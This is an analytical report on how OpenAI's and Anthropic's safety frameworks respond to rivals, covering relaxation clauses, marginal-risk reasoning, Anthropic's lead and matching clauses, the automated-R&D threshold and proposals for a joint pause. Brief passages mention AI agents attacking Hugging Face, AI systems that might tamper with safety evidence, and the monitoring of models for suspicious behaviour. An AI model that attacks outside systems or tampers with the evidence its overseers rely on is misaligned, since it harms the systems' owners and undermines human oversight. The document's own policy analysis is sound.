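| | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
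|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | A rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies on its own share being small |
| Who confirms it | Chief executive and a safety officer propose; board approves | Advisory group recommends; leadership decides | Chief executive and a safety officer; also board and Trust if the argument plays a major role |
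| What the public learns | The new policy, before it takes effect, and the overall risk from AI | That OpenAI has made a change, with support for its claim to be safer than the rival | The comparison with rivals and its part in the decision, with possible redactions |
| How far safeguards may fall | No stated limit | To just above the rival's level | To ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons; no similar minimum for other risks |

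Other companies have built such comparisons into their frameworks as a whole. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month based its thresholds on what a model would uniquely enable someone to do, so a model is less likely to meet them once a rival has released something similar.

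OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using its clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of other companies' safeguards. A rival that keeps its safeguards secret may therefore appear to have none. The clause's three conditions do not apply to the group's ordinary judgement, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

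A fixed baseline prevents part of this problem. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies made a similar comparison with 2023. A rival's release in 2026 can't make a model look less dangerous on either test, although it may still affect which safeguards the developer thinks are worth having.

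### Whether anyone has used a relaxation clause

No developer has announced that it was using such an exception. Doing so would have required OpenAI to acknowledge it publicly and Anthropic to publish a changed policy. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without using the exception. GovAI thinks this was the better choice, because using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that it added little risk "even when it wasn't" true.

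Developers have reduced their duties in other ways. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company based the change on how it expected attacks to happen and did not mention rivals. A month earlier, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because it thought the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz called that argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Either change may have been right, but a developer that can redefine what it must guard against has little reason to use a clause that requires it to prove something about a rival.

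### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to the risk others have already created. Suppose a rival has released a model that anyone can download, and this creates a 5 percent chance of a terrible biological attack. If a second developer released its own model without safeguards, the chance would rise to 5.5 percent. Withholding the second developer's model would keep the chance at 5 percent, which is only one eleventh lower, because most people who would misuse that model can use the rival's.

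Withholding the model also has drawbacks. Legitimate users lose a useful tool or move to the careless rival, and the careful developer loses income and influence that it could have used for safety. Sometimes a release may reduce the total risk. Suppose the harm is a cyberattack, and defenders using the second model can fix enough flaws to lower the danger from the rival's model from 5 to 4 percent. If the second model adds half a percentage point of risk, the total is 4.5 percent, compared with 5 percent if the developer withholds it.

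The argument depends on how much the two dangers overlap. If each model independently had a 5 percent chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The second model would then add 4.75 percentage points, more than nine times as much as before.

A large overlap is plausible for misuse, since an attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from another. It is much less plausible for accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the break-ins of 2026, for example, that did not make Anthropic's models any safer. A rival's carelessness is therefore a better reason to relax the filters that stop users from getting dangerous help than to relax the monitoring and isolation of a developer's own models. OpenAI's clause does not make this distinction. It applies to a whole area of capability, such as cybersecurity, where the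 framework requires protection against both malicious users and misaligned models.

Even a small increase in the probability of a very large harm can add a lot of expected damage. For a harm of $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, an increase of half a percentage point adds $1 billion.

### How small additions become a large total

Suppose developers A and B have similar models. Either model alone would create a 5 percent chance of harm, and both together create 5.5 percent. Each developer can correctly argue that withholding its model would remove only half a percentage point of risk, because the other's is available. These marginal risks add up to one point, yet withdrawing both models would remove all 5.5. If each developer counts only its own marginal risk, neither takes responsibility for the other 4.5 points.

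The total risk can also grow as more developers join. If ten developers follow the first careless one and each adds half a percentage point, the chance of harm doubles from 5 to 10 percent, even though each developer made a reasonable calculation about its own release. The argument for relaxing safeguards also becomes more persuasive with each release, because half a point is a tenth of the existing risk for the first follower but only about a nineteenth for the last.

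The first careless release also changes the standard for every company with a relaxation clause. Under Anthropic's old exception, a developer could have gone as low as its rival or lower, which could have given a third company grounds to go lower still. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the rival prevents this, but the least careful company still determines how low the others may go. Neither company says it will restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own. The omission matters more for a model that its maker runs itself, and can still fix or withdraw, than for one that anyone can download, which its maker cannot recall.

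Defenders can reply that a relaxation clause might discourage the first careless release, because a rival gains less from skipping safeguards if it expects competitors to relax theirs in response. Conditional promises are useful in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. The clause works only if the rival knows about it, believes the developer would use it, and would rather have everyone careful than everyone careless. OpenAI says only that it "could adjust" its requirements, which is a weak threat. The threat is even weaker if the rival also expects to escape blame for the added danger.

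The remaining objection is that the developer that would save money by relaxing its safeguards also judges how much risk this would add. No test can distinguish a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from a 5.5 percent chance, or rule out 7 percent, so wishful thinking can easily bias even a sincere estimate. OpenAI's duty to confirm the trigger rigorously helps establish the facts about the rival, if OpenAI can get them, but does much less to improve the estimate of added risk.

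### Public notice and a minimum level of safeguards

Public notice gives others a chance to contest the developer's judgement. The supposedly careless rival can publish evidence of its safeguards, and governments learn that voluntary restraint is weakening. Notice is most useful before the change takes effect, which is when Anthropic's old policy required it. OpenAI's clause does not specify when the company must acknowledge the change.

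Outsiders also need to know the safeguards' original level, because if it is vague, a developer can lower it without anyone being able to show that it has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but criticizes it for generally not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

A minimum level of safeguards limits the damage even when the developer judges badly. It matters a great deal whether that minimum is fixed or depends on the rival. To continue the example with ten followers, suppose that each adds 0.5 points without safeguards and only 0.05 with full ones:

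| What the ten followers do | Each adds | Total chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep full safeguards | 0.05 points | 5.5% |
| Keep to a fixed minimum | 0.1 points | 6% |
| Stay just above the careless rival | 0.45 points | 9.5% |
| Drop all safeguards | 0.5 points | 10% |

In this example, a rule that only requires developers to do better than the worst company prevents almost none of the damage. OpenAI's clause should be safer than that, because its first condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But each follower that lowers its safeguards to just above the careless rival's adds only 0.4 points of risk compared with keeping full safeguards, so it might conclude that the increase is not meaningful. A developer could avoid this mistake by asking what would happen if every company in its position made the same choice.

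Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections sets a fixed minimum for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the law can set another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, explains that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI can relax those extra practices on its own, but a clause in its own policy cannot release it from a legal duty.

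### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

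OpenAI's commitments treat a rival's progress differently depending on whether the rival is careful. If a careful company is about to succeed, the Charter would require OpenAI to stop competing and help it. If a careless one has built a dangerous system, the relaxation clause allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards.

Competition itself may leave too little time for safety, a danger that the Charter addresses and the marginal-risk argument leaves out. If OpenAI stops competing with the leading project and helps it instead, that project has more time and its work could become safer. The benefit is smaller if several other companies are close behind, since the leader would still have to race them.

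OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the Charter's conditions. OpenAI itself would have to judge whether another company shared its values, took safety seriously and was more likely than not to succeed within two years. Judging a rival reckless would help OpenAI keep going under either promise, because the Charter would not require it to assist that rival, and it could cite the recklessness as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

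## Restraint that binds only a leader or a matched rival

Anthropic introduced its lead clause and matching clause when it withdrew its general promise to pause. They first appeared in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under the title "Commitments Related to Competitors". The current wording is in version 3.4, which was still in force in mid-November.

Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited". It expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one applies and will then have to use its best judgement.

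### The three scenarios

The appendix has three scenarios. "Anthropic in the lead" is the lead clause, and "Competitors have strong safety measures" is the matching clause. Under the third, "General upleveling", Anthropic must try to equal a rival's better safeguard but need not stop work in the meantime.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Duty | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
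| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or imminently will, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | "Strong evidence" | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
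| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to equal it | Not necessarily |

The lead clause sets a stricter test for starting a delay than for continuing one. Anthropic needs clear evidence of a significant lead before the duty to delay begins, but the duty ends only when the company no longer believes it has such a lead. Suppose Anthropic counts 90 percent confidence as clear evidence and stops believing in its lead when its confidence falls below 50 percent. At 70 percent, it would not have to start a delay, but it would have to continue one already under way.

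During the delay, Anthropic must find a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations for the whole industry. For a highly capable model, it recommends that a developer show the following:

- No user or team, even one with a powerful state behind it, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.
- Access to the model does not significantly help malicious insiders to cause one, even those with the most access.
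- The model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself for some other reason.

Anthropic thinks the protection against theft would probably have to reach about the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It also wants developers to consider that by then AI systems may be doing much of the risk analysis and may have tampered with the evidence.

This could take a long time, but the lead clause requires Anthropic to delay only while it has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. If Anthropic is five months ahead, regards three months as a significant lead, and stops completely while its rivals keep up their pace, it must delay for only two months. It could then go ahead without the strong argument, even if it was still far from having one.

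The matching clause has no such limit, but it is harder to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic. When the clause applies, Anthropic compares each side's "overall risk reduction posture", so it can be weaker than a rival at preventing theft if it is stronger at, say, monitoring its own models. The wording doesn't specify whether Anthropic must match the most careful of its close rivals or only the least careful.

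General upleveling applies to any competitor and does not depend on a highly capable model. It can cover even expensive safeguards, because the clause compares Anthropic's cost with its rival's. For example, if OpenAI's costly new monitoring were significantly better than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to equal it.

### What makes a model "highly capable"

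In section 3.6 of the policy, Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and development. Under the same section, an outside party must review any risk report that covers such a model if the report omits information a reader would need to judge the company's conclusions.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

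- Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models' overall capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That progress is also at double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering, and not simply more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
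- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year of doubled progress would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Doubling researchers' productivity is a much easier test to meet. In informal polls and interviews in the autumn of 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The users' self-reports are unreliable, but even if they exaggerated greatly, the gap between the two measures would be wide.

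Anthropic has changed this test twice since February. The original wording, which described compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one, could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified faster progress, and compared the actual rate only with the rate the company would expect without AI's help. In July, Anthropic added the comparison with its fastest earlier rate. It also tightened the last condition, from a trend that "could" lead to greater acceleration to one that "seems likely" to.

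To see the effect of the July change, suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI helped with research. New ideas have since become harder to find, so the gain would now be 5 points without AI, but AI's help keeps it at 10. This satisfies the April wording, because progress is twice what it would be without AI. The July wording would require a gain of 20 points, twice the rate before AI helped.

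Anthropic had a sound reason for the change. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research more and more. If AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may continue at the same steady rate. But because "highly capable" is defined by this threshold, the change also made both duties to delay harder to trigger, even though Anthropic did not reword the clauses.

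### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it reported in a stock market filing that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. This explains an apparent contradiction with the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanies the model. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff.

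Outside evidence suggests that Anthropic was at least near a doubling. After an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Because the interval includes 2, the estimate doesn't establish whether the rate had doubled. METR's baseline is Anthropic's pace before October 2025, when AI may already have been helping.

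Informed people also disagreed about the timing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner writes that the evaluators calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already reached "dramatic acceleration".

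Readers outside the company cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but Anthropic needs this sort of evidence about its rivals to apply its own clauses, and they have the same reasons to withhold it.

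Meeting the threshold brings some duties that neither depend on rivals nor require a delay. For example, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research and systematically test its models' alignment. The Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

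It is less clear whether Appendix A requires one. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when it expected them, and said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. The lead clause is triggered only if a highly capable model is imminent and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon.

A rival's silence would be poor evidence of that. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, so anyone judging by its products alone would have underestimated its progress. It also admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its own work only afterward.

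### When Anthropic must delay

The next table combines the lead clause and the matching clause for cases where Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one. In other cases, neither clause requires a delay.

| | All close rivals shown to be safe | At least one close rival unsafe | Rivals' safety unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic clearly in the lead** | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or the lead is gone | Same duty | Same duty |
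| **No clear lead** | Delay until it reduces risk as well as they do | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

In the top row, "close" can only mean closest, because no rival is about to have a comparable model. Rivals' safety doesn't affect Anthropic's duty there, so the duty still applies if a company that is far behind is careless or has safeguards nobody can assess.

Four of the six cells contain a duty to delay, but Anthropic will probably have that duty less often than this count suggests. The leading companies are close together and keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic will often be in a close race with at least one rival that it knows to be unsafe or cannot assess. It has not promised to delay in that situation. The default rule also favours Anthropic, because the duty does not begin if evidence about its lead or its rivals' safety is missing.

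Anthropic may still pause in those cases. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. In the current version, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer even where no clause applies. The delay to its next pretraining run seems to be a voluntary pause of this kind, since Amodei did not attribute it to a clear lead or to careful rivals.

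### The case for these limits

Anthropic argues that pausing alone may let the least careful developer set the pace. The two duties to delay apply where this argument is weakest. If Anthropic is far ahead, it can stop for a while without anyone overtaking it, and if all its close rivals are careful, no careless one is near enough to take the lead.

The lead clause also gives the company a reason other than profit to want a lead. Amodei says Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. The clause would commit Anthropic to one such sacrifice, at least while it keeps its lead.

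The matching clause offers some reassurance to rivals that have paid for strong safeguards and may fear that a competitor will save money by doing without them. If such a company and the other close competitors can all demonstrate their safeguards, Anthropic must match them or wait. Anthropic hopes that commitments like this will help prevent an accidental race to the bottom on safety. If every developer promised only to match the others, each could wait for someone else to go first, but Anthropic has promised to publish risk reports whatever its rivals do.

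The argument is less convincing for a rival whose safety is unknown. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should pause once it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If strong evidence means 90 percent confidence, Anthropic has no duty to pause when its confidence is between 50 and 90 percent, even though pausing would be the better choice on those payoffs. The high standard protects Anthropic from pausing alone by mistake, but it also means losing some pauses that both sides would have preferred.

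Anthropic's other argument is about honesty. It writes that it "cannot commit" to acting alone on its industry-wide recommendations. GovAI agrees on balance, and thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. It values the roadmap and risk reports for their transparency, but notes that they still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For GovAI, whether the new policy does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies respond.

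### Who judges the trigger

Anthropic decides whether its own duty to delay has begun. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, interprets the policy and approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. About once a year, the company hires an outside party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

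Reviewers of the risk reports can do more. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see nearly everything, and they publish their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review when none is required. But Anthropic does not have to state in a risk report whether an Appendix A scenario applies, and it must compare itself with competitors only if it uses a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead. The public could therefore learn that Anthropic has a highly capable model without learning why the company thinks it need not delay.

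The lead clause also gives Anthropic a reason to describe its position differently to different people. A company benefits from looking far ahead of its competitors when it sells shares, but from concluding that they are close behind when it wants to avoid a delay. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, accuses Anthropic of telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement is its competitive advantage. If he is right, a reviewer would have good reason to ask Anthropic how large it thinks its lead is, although an advantage is not clear evidence that no rival will catch up soon.

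Anthropic gives no number for a "significant lead" and does not say whether to measure it in months, benchmark scores or something else. If a six-week delay is "very substantial", as Amodei believes, a three-month lead might well be significant. Someone who thinks a rival could close that gap by training one good model might disagree, and the clause's wording is consistent with both views.

### The dispute over trust

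Anthropic can also change the clauses, with its board's approval and after consulting the Trust. It may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. It published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and two of the four revisions changed the research threshold that both duties to delay depend on.

The July revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold. The timing does not prove a motive, and Anthropic publicly recorded the change and its reasons. But an outsider using the April wording to predict when Anthropic would be bound would suddenly have had to use a stricter test.

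Mowshowitz devoted two posts to version 3.0 in the spring. In the first, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its old promises. He still thinks it broke them, and that this will make it harder for people to trust the company and for AI companies and governments to coordinate. He argues that going back on its word hurts a company even when it has a strong reason and the original promise was a mistake.

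Mowshowitz's criticism matters for the new clauses because they are supposed to influence rivals. A rival that expects Anthropic to rewrite the clause when matching becomes expensive is unlikely to spend money proving that its safeguards are strong in the hope that Anthropic will match them. Mowshowitz does not measure how much trust Anthropic lost, but he reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely now expect its safety efforts to interfere little with its business plans.

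On the day of the announcement, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but he conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers setting goals.

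The new clauses are just as open to revision, since Anthropic still describes its policy as a "living document".

In his second post, on the details of the policy, Mowshowitz goes further and argues that nothing in version 3.0 is a commitment. Anthropic relies on flexible "strong arguments" and can change the policy whenever it likes, so he reads it as a plan of action and a request for trust. He expects Anthropic mostly to do what it believes is right, but sees little in the policy that would stop it from doing otherwise. He thinks the most important parts are the risk reports, the roadmap, and the requirement that senior leaders, the board and the Trust be involved in major decisions.

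His description of Appendix A is too sweeping. Anthropic writes there that it "will delay" in two situations, and it would be breaking its word if it went ahead in either without changing its policy. His description fits much better in a close race, where the appendix leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

Mowshowitz also cites a test from the AI commentator Peter Wildeford, who says that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead, then voluntary self-governance has largely failed. In the lead clause, Anthropic promises to meet this standard, but only when it has clear evidence of its lead. If it were two months ahead but unsure of it, Anthropic could fail Wildeford's test without breaking any promise in the appendix.

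## Pausing together or not at all

Anthropic's two duties to delay do not cover a close race with a rival that is careless or hard to assess. A joint pause is meant for that situation, because nobody falls behind if everyone verifiably stops. Supporters think a company that stops alone greatly weakens its own position and changes little else, while a pause by all frontier developers would give safety researchers and governments time to catch up.

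### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

Anthropic took this position in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that it published on June 4, 2026. They write that slowing AI down would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences, but could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. They want to help build systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had really stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. "If such systems existed," they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner".

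The offer therefore has two conditions: the means of verification must exist, and the other developers must actually stop. Favaro and Clark add several requirements for a pause to be worth having:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier take part.
- They come from more than one country.
- They agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
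- They settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Anthropic has not proposed terms that would meet these requirements. It does not name the developers who would have to take part, specify what would trigger or end a pause, or propose an adjudicator. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

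The offer is weak as a promise because "We expect that we would" is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour. If all its rivals stopped and Anthropic carried on, the forecast would be wrong, but the company would not have broken its word. By contrast, the company writes in the appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it "will delay" in two situations. Anthropic revised that policy about five weeks after the essay, but the appendix still has no scenario for a joint pause. The June wording also lets the company choose between slowing down and pausing, and does not specify how much slower would be enough.

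The offer has been harder to interpret since November 30, when Amodei rejected any pause as infeasible and undesirable in his second essay on pacing. His view is partly compatible with the offer. A joint pause is infeasible as long as nobody can verify it, and his worry that authoritarian states might build AI first would not apply to a pause they had verifiably joined. But he also objects that a pause would delay great benefits and that people can build AI safely without one, and these objections would apply even to a perfectly verified pause. A rival considering the June offer would have to ask Anthropic whether it still stood.

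### The objection that the offer is free

An offer that nobody can accept costs almost nothing to make. If, to use invented figures, Anthropic saw a 1 percent chance that its rivals would accept, and the pause would then cost it $10 billion, the expected cost of the offer would be $100 million. That is about 0.01 percent of the company's value at the time, which Fortune (2026) put at almost $1 trillion.

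The AI researcher Gary Marcus made this objection within days. Outlook Business reports that he saw the essay as a rhetorical play ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, and quotes him saying the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". The timing invited suspicion, because Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for the flotation only days earlier, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). When Amodei returned to the subject in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race. Anthropic had floated at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion by the start of December, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Hot Air.

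The flotation is ambiguous evidence about Anthropic's motives. To investors, a warning that AI may soon build itself is a sign that the product is powerful, but a believable promise to stop building it should frighten them. They could be comfortable with both if they expected the conditions never to be met, which fits Marcus' reading. On the other hand, the later stock market filing, as Mowshowitz describes it, repeats the condition, and a false statement there would have worse consequences for Anthropic than one in an essay.

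Even an offer that takes little to make can be useful in an assurance game, because developers that publicly offer to pause may doubt each other less. A developer would show that its offer is sincere, and not just an advertisement, by putting resources into the conditions a joint pause still lacks. Anthropic said in June that it would research verification, bring policymakers and other AI companies together, and publish the results. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who could one day give rivals some of the evidence a joint pause needs. It has not published pause terms that a rival could sign.

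### What other developers have offered

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported a universal pause five months before Anthropic's essay. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied, according to Robert Wright's account, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. He said he had always dreamed that, as AGI came close, "we would maybe collaborate, you know, in a scientific way".

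His answer is a weaker commitment than it sounds. Chang's question assumed that everyone else had already agreed, which is the hard part. She also asked what he would advocate, and he did not say that Google would stop. Hassabis has long thought that cooperation on AGI "has to be international", though he had no specific plan for it when he said so in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

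Hassabis proposed a testing body in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes it as modelled on the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The tests could delay a release but would not stop training, and a developer's duties would not depend on what its rivals did.

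The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out the same month and now has 1,386 signatories. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They say the world may need "the option to buy time", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for it.

The signatories do not ask anyone to pause. They propose no trigger or length for a slowdown, and they do not commit themselves or their employers to one. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

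The petition may still make a joint pause easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each developer now knows that senior people at its rivals share its worry, and that those rivals also know the worry is shared. Schulman also wants companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordinating before the government gets involved. But none of the 20 signatories listed first works for a Chinese company, so the petition gives little reason to think that the requirement for several countries to take part will be met.

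### Coordination in Amodei's September essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, comes closer to a plan. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

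The first of Amodei's three steps is embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In one example of such a standard from *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would need specified alignment certificates before its developer could proceed. According to the firm, Amodei also suggests that companies could limit their computing power, the nature of their training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

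Amodei's plan is to slow down AI development. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a company that met the standards could train continuously. He also relaxes Favaro and Clark's June requirement that several countries join a pause from the start, and would let democratic countries begin without China. To stop China from overtaking them, he relies on restricting its access to advanced chips and on better protection against the theft and copying of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

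The second step is only partly voluntary. Amodei wants companies to start working on standards together because laws take time, but he thinks regulation would be most effective, since it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. Some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown.

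Rival chief executives were more welcoming. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to adopt embedded evaluators, but he did not commit OpenAI to the second step. Musk first replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats as less than a full endorsement. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's main worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build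 the next one.

Anthropic alone among the leading developers appears to have made a conditional offer to pause by early December 2026:

| Developer | Closest thing to an offer | Has the company offered to pause if others do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June essay: it expects that it would slow down or pause if others verifiably did | Yes, as an expectation |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis would probably advocate a pause that all the others were willing to join | No; he gave a personal view |
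| OpenAI | Altman supports pacing; the 2018 Charter promises to stop competing with a careful project close to AGI | No; the Charter does not ask others to stop |
| xAI | Musk supports Amodei's call but expects research to continue | No |
| Meta | Its AI division's chief scientist signed the July petition | No |
| Chinese developers | None known | No |

Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

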